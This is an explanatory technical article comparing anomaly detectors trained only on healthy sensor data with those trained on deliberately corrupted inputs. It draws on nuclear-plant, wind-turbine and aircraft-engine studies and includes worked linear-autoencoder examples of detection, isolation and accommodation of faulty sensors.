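# Training anomaly detectors on healthy data or on corrupted inputs: how the models behave when sensors fail

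## What are these detectors, and how do sensors fail?

An industrial anomaly detector compares a machine's sensor readings with those a healthy machine would give under the same conditions, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The healthy values come from a model that engineers fit to past recordings of the machine. Research groups in the United States began developing such monitoring for nuclear plants in the 1980s. Operators and researchers have since applied it to wind turbines, aircraft engines and chemical processes.

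Some operators want early warning of damage to the machine, such as a worn bearing, while others want to check the sensors themselves. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (Hines, Garvey and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains the second use. Nuclear plants traditionally recalibrate their instruments by hand at every refuelling outage. Typically fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 instruments need correction, while a sensor that fails between outages can go unnoticed for up to 24 months. A model that checks the readings while the plant runs could find faulty instruments sooner and avoid unnecessary recalibration of the others.

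The model takes sensor readings as input, and those readings can be wrong. When they are, the model's output depends on its training. Its builders may have used only healthy data, recorded while the machine and its sensors both worked properly, or they may have deliberately corrupted some of the inputs.

### One monitoring cycle

Most systems follow the same steps. The model takes a set of readings x and outputs an expected value for each sensor. The residual is the reading minus the expected value. A decision rule then checks whether the residuals are too large to be ordinary noise.

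In an example with invented figures, the temperature sensor on a wind turbine's gearbox bearing reads 71 °C. From this reading and others, such as the oil temperature, power output and wind speed, the model computes that the bearing would be at 61 °C in a healthy turbine. The residual is therefore +10 °C. If residuals on healthy data almost never exceed 3 °C, the system raises an alarm.

The threshold has to be set on healthy data because there is usually no other data to use. Hsu, Frusque and Fink (2023) tested a typical method on simulated aircraft engines in *A Comparison of Residual-based Methods on Fault Detection*. For each sensor, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the residual's size on healthy flights and set the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. To avoid false alarms, they averaged the residual over each flight and raised the alarm only after three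 consecutive flights above the threshold. These precautions delay the alarm, and so does a fault that starts small. In one engine, the fault began at flight 24, and the alarm came at flight 40 with one type of model and at flight 52 with another.

### Noticing, naming and replacing

Raising an alarm is the first of three tasks in handling a sensor fault. *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (Fu and Yan, 2024) uses the customary names for them: detection, isolation and accommodation. In the turbine example, detection means noticing that something is wrong. Isolation means working out that the bearing sensor, rather than the oil sensor next to it, is faulty. Accommodation means replacing the 71 °C reading with an estimate, here 61 °C, so that the control system and any later analysis can carry on.

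A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Detection requires only that some residual grows large, and many systems add the residuals of all sensors into one number. Isolation requires the large residual to appear on the right sensor. That can fail because a wrong bearing temperature at the input may also shift the expected oil temperature and produce a false residual on a healthy sensor (engineers call this spillover). Accommodation is the most demanding because the estimate has to be close to the true temperature. In the example, an expected value of 65 °C would still set off the alarm, but it would be 4 °C off as a replacement reading.

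### Sensor fault or process fault?

So far the example has assumed that the sensor is wrong. The bearing might really be at 71 °C.

*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) defines a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the observed signal while nothing is wrong with the system under test. In a process fault, the machine has changed or been damaged, and the sensors measure the change correctly. Replacing a faulty reading with the healthy estimate corrects the error, but replacing a correct reading from an overheating bearing hides the damage.

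A single residual cannot show whether the machine or the sensor has failed. The other sensors may help. A bearing that is truly hot tends to warm the oil around it and may vibrate more, whereas a faulty thermometer changes only its own reading. Balaban and colleagues tried to use such clues on an electromechanical actuator, a motor-driven device that moves a load along a screw. They ran it with real mechanical damage and added sensor faults to the recordings afterwards. They trained a small neural network on labelled examples to distinguish the healthy state, two mechanical faults and four sensor faults. A jammed ball or a damaged screw surface raised the temperature reading, much as a constant error in the thermometer did. When that error was small, the network more often detected a fault without identifying it, in up to 18% of cases. The network had learned from examples of every fault,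 which most monitoring models do not have.

Slow sensor errors are particularly hard to recognise because wear in a component can produce the same gradual trend. Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen (2026), in *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction*, found temperature sensors in operating wind farms whose readings drifted up or down over long periods, sometimes without ever reaching an implausible value.

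### The usual sensor faults

Balaban and colleagues sorted sensor faults by their effect on the signal rather than by physical cause, into bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard faults. Jesus and colleagues (2017) made a similar list for a different field in *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks*, adding outliers and trimming (clipping). Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) merged the two lists into one set of formulas in *From Faults to Features*, which the table follows. Here x is the reading a working sensor would give, including its ordinary noise, and y is the faulty sensor's output.

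| Fault | Formula | On a bearing thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + b | always 10 °C too high |
| Drift | y = x + b(t) | an error that grows month by month |
| Scaling | y = a·x | always 20% too high |
| Noise | y = x + e(t), with e(t) random, averaging zero and much larger than ordinary noise | jumps around the true value |
| Stuck value (hard fault) | y = C | 40 °C whatever the bearing does, or zero after a loss of signal |
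| Outliers | y = x + g(t)·d(t), where g(t) is 1 at random moments and otherwise 0 | a few isolated, wild readings |
| Clipping | y = l if x < l; y = u if x > u; otherwise y = x | correct up to 80 °C, then 80 °C for anything hotter |

These names do not always mean the same thing from paper to paper. Balaban and colleagues' formula for noise replaces the true signal with a random series, while most later work adds the noise to the true signal, as the table does. Any of the faults can also come and go at random, and Balaban and colleagues consider these intermittent faults the hardest to track.

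Sensor faults have ordinary physical causes. A thermocouple (a temperature sensor made of two joined metals) that comes partly loose from the surface is cooler than the machine, which gives its readings a bias. Long exposure to heat changes the composition of its metals and causes drift. A crack in the crystal of a vibration sensor scales the signal.

Balaban and colleagues collected figures on the size of sensor faults from earlier publications. Biases ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, with a median of 20%, and drifts had reached between 6% and 75% by the end of the record. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the team found so few reports of actual sensor faults that they had to pool data from fuel-flow meters, thermometers, accelerometers and other instruments.

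Experimenters are therefore largely free to choose how severe a simulated fault should be, and their choices differ. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), drift at the highest severity grows to three standard deviations of the sensor's normal variation, and only one sensor is disturbed at a time. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), the strongest drift is 0.75 standard deviations, but it can affect up to half of the eligible sensors at once. A model that withstands drift in one of these tests may not withstand it in the other. Windmann and colleagues also include faults outside the table, such as gaps in the data and stretches of the record that run too fast or too slow.

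Real faults are more complicated than any of the formulas. Several that Chesterman and colleagues show combine a bias with a scaling error. Some of the errors persisted for several years, because operators often do not notice a bad sensor at once and then tend to wait for scheduled maintenance to replace it.

### Where the expected values come from

Most of these detectors use a reconstruction model, which takes in all the sensor readings and estimates what the same sensors would read on a healthy machine. The usual neural network for this is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the readings into a shorter list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the readings from that list.

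The narrow point between the two is the bottleneck. Without some such limit, the network could learn to copy each input to its output, and every residual would be zero whether or not there was a fault. The NRC study gives an example with four sensors linked by a single relationship, so one number in the bottleneck is enough to rebuild all four readings. The bottleneck removes whatever does not fit the relationship, which is mostly random noise. Hsu and colleagues compressed 18 signals from an aircraft engine into a bottleneck of eight values. Fu and Yan point out that compression loses some useful information along with the noise.

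Detectors can also be built without neural networks. Auto-associative kernel regression, for example, stores healthy readings and outputs a weighted average of those closest to the current readings. Several US nuclear plants had tried it by 2008.

A second approach predicts one sensor's reading from the others. For example, a model estimates the bearing temperature from the oil temperature, power output and other readings, but never from the bearing sensor itself. A fault in the bearing sensor then cannot affect the estimate, although a fault in the oil sensor can. Engineers call such a model a virtual sensor when they use it in place of a measurement that would be too difficult or expensive to make.

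Forecasting models predict the next readings from past ones. Windmann and colleagues, for instance, feed their models 96 hours of history to forecast the next 6 or 96 hours. The models forecast each reading without using it as an input, so a sudden fault stands out at first. If the fault persists, faulty readings soon fill the history the models use.

### Why engineers train on healthy data

Most of these models have had only healthy data to learn from, partly because faults are rare compared with normal operation. Chesterman and colleagues had about 1,000 turbine-years of data from 136 offshore turbines, but the industrial partners' list of relevant gearbox and generator failures had only 22 entries. Faults also vary, and Fu and Yan note that a method built around a fixed set of fault types may struggle when a new type appears. It is also hard to produce a particular sensor fault on demand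 in a working machine.

Windmann and colleagues stress that sensor faults are routine in industrial data, and the wind farm recordings contained many of them. But labelled examples that record which sensor failed, when, and how are scarce.

Healthy data have no labels either, so engineers have to decide what counts as healthy. Hsu and colleagues took the first 16 flights of each engine. Chesterman and colleagues treated any stoppage of more than seven days as a major failure, discarded the 90 days before it and the five days after it, and counted the rest as healthy. They trained on data from a single year to cover all seasons, and removed sensor errors using thresholds set by experts. Such rules are sensible, but a slow drift that stays within plausible limits can go undetected, and the model then learns it as normal.

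A larger difficulty appears once the model is in use, because a faulty reading can put the input out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. Training does not determine what the model outputs for such data. The reading need not be extreme to have this effect. A bearing temperature of 70 °C may be normal at full power in summer, but the same reading from an idle turbine in January may match nothing in the training data, even though each value is familiar by itself. According to the NRC study, the results of nonlinear models cannot be trusted outside the conditions they have learned; a linear model at least continues along a known straight line.

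Detection by residuals depends on the model producing useful output when a reading is false. Hsu and colleagues give the usual reasoning, that a model trained only on healthy data will produce large residuals on anything else. It often does, but healthy-only training teaches the model to reproduce healthy readings and does not directly constrain its output when one of them is false. This is Fu and Yan's main objection to healthy-only training.

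The alternative is corrupted-input training. Let f be the model, x a set of healthy readings and c(x) a copy that the engineers have altered. For a reconstruction model, healthy-only training adjusts f to minimize the average of ‖f(x) − x‖², the squared difference between the output and the healthy readings. Corrupted-input training instead minimizes the average of ‖f(c(x)) − x‖², so the model receives the altered readings but is still trained to output the healthy ones. The engineers may add random noise, simulate a fault from the table above, or mask some readings, which means hiding them or overwriting them with a filler value. Because they make the corruption themselves, they know the correct answer for every example and need no recordings of real faults.

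## What does a model trained only on healthy data do with a faulty reading?

Training only on healthy data does not determine how the model responds to a false reading, which looks like an advantage for detection. The model is usually expected to make large errors on unfamiliar data, and *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes the same assumption. This approach requires no list of faults. A drifting thermometer, a cracked vibration sensor and a previously unrecorded kind of damage should all set off the alarm, because none of them occurred in training.

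The same behaviour is a defect for isolation and accommodation, because spillover can make every estimate wrong even when the alarm goes off as intended. Chesterman and colleagues saw such spillover on real wind turbines.

A wrong estimate can help or hinder detection. If the estimate stayed at the true value, the residual would equal the fault. The residual grows if the estimate moves away from the faulty reading and shrinks if it moves towards it. In the simplest models, the estimate always moves towards the faulty reading.

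### Three sensors, one of them wrong

Suppose three thermometers measure the same temperature, and the vector x holds their readings, each minus its training mean. In the healthy data, the readings rise and fall together, apart from a little independent noise of equal size. The smallest useful autoencoder for them is linear, with a single number in the bottleneck. Training it to minimize the squared error finds the direction in which the healthy readings vary most, their first principal component, which here is v = (1, 1, 1)/√3. The encoder computes z = v·x, and the decoder outputs zv.

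Suppose the true deviation is 0 but sensor 1 reads +3. The input is x = (3, 0, 0), so z = 3/√3 = √3 and the output is (1, 1, 1), where each value is the average of the three readings.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Detection works here, although the residual for sensor 1 is a third smaller than the fault. Isolation is less reliable. Sensor 1 has the largest residual, but if each sensor has an alarm limit of 0.5, all three alarms go off. Raising the limit to 1.5 stops the two false alarms, but an error in sensor 1 then goes undetected until it reaches 2.25. For accommodation, replacing the reading of 3 with the estimate of 1 removes only two-thirds of the error. Replacing all three readings would also introduce an error of 1 into the two correct readings.

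Isolation fails with two faulty sensors. If sensors 1 and 2 both read +3 and the healthy sensor reads 0, the average is 2 and the residuals are 1, 1 and −2. The healthy sensor has the residual furthest from zero, so it looks the most faulty.

The same calculation works for any linear autoencoder. With n sensors and d numbers in the bottleneck, the output is Px, where the matrix P projects the readings x onto the d directions learned in training. An error in sensor i shifts that sensor's estimate by Pᵢᵢ times the error, where Pᵢᵢ is between 0 and 1. The n values of Pᵢᵢ add up to d, so a sensor's estimate shifts by d/n of its error on average. For a linear model with the dimensions that Hsu and colleagues used, 18 signals and a bottleneck of eight, the average shift would be 44% of the error.

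The errors passed to the other sensors depend on the same number. Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once (P² = P), from which it follows that

Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pⱼᵢ² = Pᵢᵢ(1 − Pᵢᵢ).

The right-hand side is zero only when Pᵢᵢ is 0 or 1, so a linear autoencoder avoids spillover from a sensor only if it ignores that sensor or copies it exactly.

### Measuring how far the estimates move

Nonlinear models have no such formula, so engineers measure the effect. Hines and colleagues first run a healthy recording through the model and keep the estimates. They then add an artificial drift to one sensor, run the recording again and compare, and repeat this for each sensor in turn. Let x and x̂ be the readings and estimates in the healthy run, and x′ and x̂′ those in the run with a drift on sensor i. Over N samples, numbered k, the two measures are:

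auto-sensitivity of sensor i: Aᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ |x̂′ₖᵢ − x̂ₖᵢ| / |x′ₖᵢ − xₖᵢ|

cross-sensitivity of sensor j to sensor i: Cⱼᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ |x̂′ₖⱼ − x̂ₖⱼ| / |x′ₖᵢ − xₖᵢ|

Each is the change in an estimate as a fraction of the error that caused it. In the three-thermometer example both are 1/3.

Auto-sensitivity (A) affects detection because the residual is the fault multiplied by (1 − A). With an auto-sensitivity of 0.2, a sensor has to drift by 1.25% to produce a residual of 1%. With an auto-sensitivity of 1, the estimate fully follows the fault, so the residual stays at zero. If U is the model's uncertainty at the 95% level, the smallest drift that engineers can confidently detect is U/(1 − A). This formula assumes that the estimate moves in the same direction as the fault, but A doesn't show the direction because it is defined with absolute values.

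Isolating the faulty sensor depends on both measures, because its residual is the largest only if 1 − A exceeds every other sensor's cross-sensitivity to it.

Both measures are averages, so they can hide variation. A model may be more sensitive in one operating condition than in another, so Hines and colleagues recommend test data that cover the whole operating range. Where individual values vary widely, they suggest averaging only the worst 5% or 10%. The size of the test fault can also matter, since a nonlinear model may follow a small error closely but a large one much less closely.

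### Results from nuclear plants

Hines and colleagues measured both sensitivities for auto-associative kernel regression, which averages stored healthy readings. Their data came from a nuclear plant running at high power in 2001. The model stored 500 sets of readings from March to June. They tuned it on data from July to mid-August and measured its performance on data from mid-August to mid-October.

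One version covered three sensors that all measured the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. This is close to the three-thermometer example, but the estimates moved further toward the faulty readings than a simple average would. The auto-sensitivities were 0.47, 0.71 and 0.43, and the average cross-sensitivities were between 0.27 and 0.36. If the second sensor drifted by 1%, its own residual would be only 0.29%, and the two healthy sensors would have false residuals of about the same size. An engineer could therefore see that something was wrong but could hardly tell which sensor to replace.

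A larger version covered nine sensors for feedwater flow, steam flow, turbine pressure and steam pressure. Spillover was weaker, with average cross-sensitivities of 0.05 to 0.15. Auto-sensitivity ranged from 0.08 for one turbine pressure sensor to 0.71 for one steam flow sensor. The smallest detectable drift was about 0.1% of the measuring range for the best sensor and 3.6% for the worst. Plants generally aim for about 1%, and Hines and colleagues concluded that several of these sensors might be poor candidates for less frequent calibration. They attributed the weak results for the flow sensors partly to noise.

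With more healthy data, the estimates still followed the faults about as closely. When the team stored 7,500 sets of readings instead of 500, the average auto-sensitivity of the nine sensors rose from 0.41 to 0.43, while the average cross-sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

Seo, Ha and colleagues in Korea obtained much lower sensitivities with a different model in *Detection of Sensor Degradation Using K-means Clustering and Support Vector Regression* (2011). They used 11 signals from the start-up of the Kori Unit 3 reactor, including reactor power, water levels, flows and a coolant temperature. They compressed the signals into a few principal components and fitted a support vector regression (a method that builds a smooth function from selected training examples) for each sensor. The average sensitivity was 0.093, or 0.091 when they first divided the data into two groups of similar conditions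 and trained a model for each group.

In one of their tests, the feedwater flow reading drifted upwards to an error of 5%. The grouped model was less sensitive to this drift, but it made a large error when the plant's operating state changed suddenly. The test was also fairly easy, because all 2,290 observations came from the same 38 hours and the group alternated training and test samples through the recording. Hines and colleagues, by contrast, tested their model on later months.

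Grouping the data cut the average squared error on healthy readings by more than 60%, but sensitivity fell by only about 2%. A model's accuracy on healthy data is therefore a poor predictor of how it behaves when a sensor fails.

Hines and colleagues report sensitivities for neural autoencoders only from simulated signals. They generated four signals as simple functions of time with added noise, and made each in turn drift by two standard deviations. They compared an autoencoder with two bottleneck units to kernel regression and to the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET), which is closely related to kernel regression but weights the stored readings differently. The table shows these results beside those from the plants, with averages in brackets.

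| Model | Test data | Auto-sensitivity | Cross-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | Plant, 3 level sensors | 0.43–0.71 (0.54) | 0.27–0.36 (0.31) |
| Kernel regression | Plant, 9 flow and pressure sensors | 0.08–0.71 (0.41) | 0.05–0.15 (0.11) |
| Support vector regression, grouped data | Plant, 11 mixed signals | (0.09) | not reported |
| Kernel regression | Simulated, 4 signals | 0.62–0.84 (0.72) | 0.07–0.22 (0.17) |
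| MSET | Simulated, 4 signals | 0.39–0.54 (0.46) | 0.09–0.29 (0.20) |
| Autoencoder | Simulated, 4 signals | 0.47–0.61 (0.53) | 0.13–0.41 (0.30) |

The autoencoder's average auto-sensitivity is close to 0.5, the value a linear model with two components and four sensors would have. The autoencoder also had the worst spillover of the three models in that test. These results don't establish a general ranking of the methods. Only two of the four simulated signals were strongly correlated, and Hines and colleagues say that such signals would probably not give a usable calibration monitor. The plant tests used different sensors and operating conditions, so their results are not directly comparable either.

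### When the model reproduces the anomaly

An auto-sensitivity of 0.7 means the model copies most of the fault into its output. In the worst case, it copies an abnormal input completely, and even detection fails.

Suppose, for example, that the three thermometers' common temperature never strayed more than 2 degrees from its mean in training, and that all three now read +30. The average is also +30, so every residual is zero. The model raises no alarm, whether the machine is badly overheated or someone calibrated all three sensors against the same faulty reference.

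Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder with a bottleneck can miss anomalies, even if its training data contain none. The model reproduces without error any input that lies exactly along the directions it has learned, so an input can be arbitrarily far from every training example and still have a residual of zero.

Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Many autoencoders use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units that switch on or off, so the network is linear from there on. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data with a single number in the bottleneck. One network reproduced points well outside the data almost perfectly, with a lower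 error than in much of the area containing the normal points.

Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, largely avoided this problem. But when the normal data formed two separate clusters, points in a strip between them had lower error than many of the normal points. In machine monitoring, the clusters might be two operating modes, and the strip might be a mixture of them that never occurs in a healthy machine. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks.

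For a more realistic case, Bouman and Heskes used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with only two numbers in the bottleneck so that it could not simply copy its input. They then searched the bottleneck's two-dimensional space for images that the network reproduced too well. One resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reproduced training image.

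The failure appeared in only some networks. It depended on the choice of digits and on the random numbers used to initialise training, and it sometimes disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. An engineer who has only healthy recordings cannot tell from the model's performance on them whether it has this weakness. Bouman and Heskes recommend deliberately searching for inputs that cause the failure before relying on a detector.

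These results prove that undetected anomalies exist, but not that they are common, because the researchers constructed their examples. A fault in one of several closely related sensors usually breaks the relationship between them, as (3, 0, 0) does in the thermometer example, and so leaves some residual. The greater danger is a change that keeps the readings consistent with one another, such as a shared calibration error or a process fault that moves all the sensors along a pattern found in the healthy data.

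Other researchers also recognise that an autoencoder's error is an imperfect measure of abnormality. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, includes an autoencoder among its detectors but warns against reading its error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) proposes a different training objective, in which the model learns how probable each input is under the training data, so that improbable inputs always have a high error.

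### Too wide or too narrow

A narrower bottleneck helps reduce copying. In a linear model, it lowers the average auto-sensitivity, d/n. It limits the number of directions the model can reproduce, but not how far readings can move along them. It can also become too narrow to represent the healthy data.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) takes up Bouman and Heskes' findings and treats the two errors as opposites. An invented example illustrates the argument. A plant runs either pump A or pump B, never both, and each pump has a flow meter, so healthy readings have the form (a, 0) or (0, b). A linear model that reproduces both forms exactly must also reproduce any sum of them, such as (5, 5). If pump A is running and the meter on the idle pump B wrongly shows a flow of 5, the model reproduces the false reading with zero residual and so misses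 an ordinary single-sensor fault.

With only one number in the bottleneck, a linear model cannot reproduce both operating modes. It then produces residuals on healthy readings, so engineers have to accept false alarms or raise the threshold. Yamaç and colleagues argue that the model should reproduce readings from the two modes but not readings that fall between them, which requires a nonlinear network. Training a network to reconstruct healthy data does not by itself lead to this solution.

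They therefore add altered inputs to the training. In the notation of the previous section, where c(x) is the altered copy of a healthy input x, the added loss is

‖f(c(x)) − x‖ + max(0, α‖c(x) − x‖ − ‖f(c(x)) − c(x)‖).

The first term pulls the output towards the healthy values, as in other corrupted-input training. The second pushes it away from the altered values when it comes too close to them. The minimum distance, set by α, grows with the size of the alteration. Yamaç and colleagues report better anomaly detection on standard benchmarks and on types of image damage absent from training. Their mathematical guarantee holds only near the alterations used in training. They worked with images and heart recordings, so the method has yet to be tested on industrial sensor faults.

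### Limiting the influence of a faulty reading

Kernel regression has some protection against copying extreme values, because its output is an average of stored healthy readings and can never leave their range. Three thermometers at +30 would produce large residuals, because no stored temperature deviates from the mean by more than 2. Some researchers have added a memory of normal examples to autoencoders for a similar reason, but Bouman and Heskes note that this makes the network much worse at reconstruction and harder to train.

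A monitoring system can also check for unfamiliar inputs directly, without waiting for a large residual. Hines and colleagues recommend giving each estimate a reliability score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if any reading lies outside its training range, and otherwise depends on how closely the current readings resemble the nearest stored ones. This check would catch the three thermometers at +30 even with a linear autoencoder. However, a low score does not distinguish a faulty sensor from a healthy machine in new conditions.

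Neither measure prevents spillover from a faulty reading within the normal range. To address this, Hines and colleagues changed how kernel regression calculates the distance between current and stored readings. The usual Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, which gives a single bad reading a great deal of influence. They tried the L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences, and the robust Euclidean distance, which leaves out the largest squared difference on the assumption that one sensor may be wrong.

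The thermometer example shows why this can work. Suppose the stored healthy readings have the form (a, a, a) and the current input is (3, 0, 0). The squared Euclidean distance is (3 − a)² + 2a², which is smallest at a = 1, the same wrong answer the linear autoencoder gave. The L1 distance is |3 − a| + 2|a|, which is smallest at a = 0. The robust Euclidean distance is also smallest at a = 0, because it drops the faulty sensor's difference. With either of these last two distances, a model that relies mainly on the closest stored readings estimates 0 for every sensor. The residuals are then 3, 0 and 0, so all three tasks succeed.

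On the plant's three pressurizer sensors, the L1 distance lowered the average auto-sensitivity only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.50. The robust Euclidean distance lowered it to 0.18 and cut the average cross-sensitivity from 0.31 to 0.14. For the second sensor, whose faults had been hard to isolate, auto-sensitivity fell from 0.71 to 0.26. The benefit was much smaller in the nine-sensor model, where the average auto-sensitivity fell only from 0.41 to 0.38 and three sensors became more sensitive to their own faults.

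The method also relies on the assumption that only one sensor is bad. If two of the three thermometers read +3, the robust distance is smallest at a = 3, because it now drops the healthy sensor's difference. The model outputs 3 for all three, so the residuals are 0 for the two faulty sensors and −3 for the healthy one. Fu and Yan's masked model instead learns during training to estimate sensors that are hidden from it.

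## How does training on corrupted inputs change the model?

In one step of corrupted-input training for the three thermometers of the previous section, the training program takes a healthy set of readings, such as x = (1, 1, 1), and alters a copy of it. For example, adding −4 to sensor 2 gives x′ = (1, −3, 1). The model receives x′ and outputs f(x′). The program then computes the squared distance between f(x′) and the original x, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this many times with new random alterations lowers the average of ‖f(x′) − x‖².

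Copying the input is no longer a good solution, so the model no longer needs a bottleneck to prevent it. A model that outputs (1, −3, 1) has a squared error of 16 on this example, whereas a perfect copier would have no error under healthy-only training. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) describes networks trained on 784-pixel images, the best of which typically had about 2,000 units in their first hidden layer.

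The program has to vary which sensor it corrupts. If it always corrupted sensor 1, the best linear model would give that sensor no weight and average the other two. An error of 3 in sensor 2 would then shift every estimate by 1.5, compared with 1 after healthy-only training. In *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues trained a network to judge the condition of vehicle fuel systems from 149 signals. They replaced a different random subset of signals with noise in every training example, because a network learns to ignore signals that are always noisy.

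### Moving readings back towards the healthy set

Several healthy states can lead to the same corrupted readings, and the model has to give one output for all of them. When training minimizes squared error, the best output is the average of those states, weighted by how probable each one is given those readings. Corruption usually makes a combination of readings less probable, so the average tends to lie back toward more probable combinations.

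Vincent and colleagues describe this geometrically. Related sensors produce only a small part of the space of possible combinations of readings. For the three thermometers, that part is the line on which all three agree. Corruption usually moves readings off the line, and the model learns to move them back, with larger steps for readings further away.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, derived a formula for the size and direction of the step. It applies to a sufficiently flexible model trained with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of small variance s² on every sensor:

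f(x) − x ≈ s² · ∇ log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability density of healthy readings. The gradient ∇ log p(x) points in the direction in which log p(x) rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. The model shifts each reading towards more probable healthy readings. The shift is larger where log p(x) is steeper and where the training noise was stronger.

Suppose a single bearing sensor's healthy readings follow a bell curve around 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. At 64 °C, the slope of log p is −(64 − 60)/2² = −1. With training noise of 0.5 °C, s² is 0.25, so the formula gives an output of 63.75 °C, close to the exact optimum of 63.76 °C. With training noise of 2 °C, the formula gives 60 °C but the exact optimum is 62 °C, so the approximation fails once the noise is as large as the healthy variation. This limits the formula's practical use, because Bengio, Yao and colleagues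 (2013) note in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* that the best results in practice come from noise comparable to the whole range of the input.

Alain and Bengio also show what small noise does to the two sensitivities from the previous section. Training with it is nearly equivalent to minimizing the healthy-data average of

‖f(x) − x‖² + s² Σᵢⱼ (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ)².

Each derivative is the change in one estimate per unit of error in one reading. For small faults, the derivatives with i = j correspond to the auto-sensitivities and the others to the cross-sensitivities. Training with noise therefore penalizes both sensitivities directly, but reducing them leads to some additional error on healthy readings.

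The residual is f(x) − x with the opposite sign, so by the same formula it reflects how steeply the probability changes at a reading rather than how improbable the reading is. Midway between two groups of healthy readings, the pulls towards the two groups cancel. The residual there can be close to zero, so a detector can miss such readings even if no healthy machine ever produces them. Alain and Bengio observed this cancellation between the arms of a spiral in two-dimensional test data. Bouman and Heskes later found a similar blind spot between two clusters in ordinary autoencoders, and adding noise to the training inputs does not by itself remove it.

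### Only where the corruption reaches

Training can correct the model's output only for inputs that the training program generates. If the added errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, about 0.3% of them exceed 3 °C and practically none reach 10 °C. The model's response to a 10 °C error is then as undetermined as under healthy-only training.

Alain and Bengio trained one of their networks on the spiral with very little noise. It behaved correctly close to the spiral, but further away its corrections no longer led back to the data. They warn that such a network can map a point far from the data to itself. In an anomaly detector, that point would be an abnormal input with a residual of zero.

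More noise usually solved the problem in their experiments, but too much gave the model a blurred picture of the data. For ten-dimensional data that ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5, they chose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With sensor data, the corruption likewise has to be large enough to cover plausible faults but small enough to preserve real differences between operating conditions.

Bengio and colleagues tried a more targeted method called walkback training. The program corrupts a training example, runs it through the model, corrupts the output and runs that through the model again, for a random number of rounds. Each corrupted version becomes a training input, with the original example as its target. This finds inputs that the model would drift towards and trains it to return from them. On handwritten digits, walkback raised a lower bound on the log-likelihood of test images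 from −142 to −116, where higher is better. This bound measures how well the model generates images, so the result is only indirect evidence about sensor faults.

### The three thermometers again

In a linear model the effect of corruption can be worked out exactly. Let the output be Wx′, where x′ = x + e and the error e averages zero and is independent of x. The training error then splits into two parts:

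average of ‖Wx′ − x‖² = average of ‖Wx − x‖² + average of ‖We‖²

The first part is the error on healthy readings, and the second is the effect of the corruption on the estimates. If C is the covariance matrix of the healthy readings and D that of the corruption, the sum is smallest when W(C + D) = C, which gives

W = C(C + D)⁻¹.

If the thermometers' common temperature has a variance of 1 and we neglect their ordinary noise, every entry of C is 1. In each training sample, the program picks one sensor at random and adds an error with a variance of 3. Each sensor receives an error in a third of the samples, so its average corruption variance is 1. The program never corrupts two sensors together, so D is the identity matrix. Every entry of W is then 1/4, compared with 1/3 after training on healthy data alone.

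| | Healthy-only training | Corrupted-input training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each reading | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Estimates when sensor 1 alone wrongly reads +3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Residuals in that case | 2, −1, −1 | 2.25, −0.75, −0.75 |
| Estimates when all three are truly at +3 | 3, 3, 3 | 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 |
| Residuals in that case | 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average squared error per sensor, healthy inputs | 0 | 0.06 |
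| Average squared error per sensor, corrupted inputs | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Training on corrupted inputs makes all three tasks slightly easier when one sensor fails. The faulty sensor's residual is larger, and is now three times the size of the false residuals on its neighbours instead of twice. Replacing the faulty reading with the model's estimate removes 75% of the error instead of 67%.

The linear model trained on corrupted inputs can also raise false alarms when all the sensors are working. A true rise of 3 on all three sensors leaves a residual of 0.75 on each, which would set off every alarm with a limit of 0.5. This happens because the training makes the model less sensitive to all changes in its inputs, including real ones.

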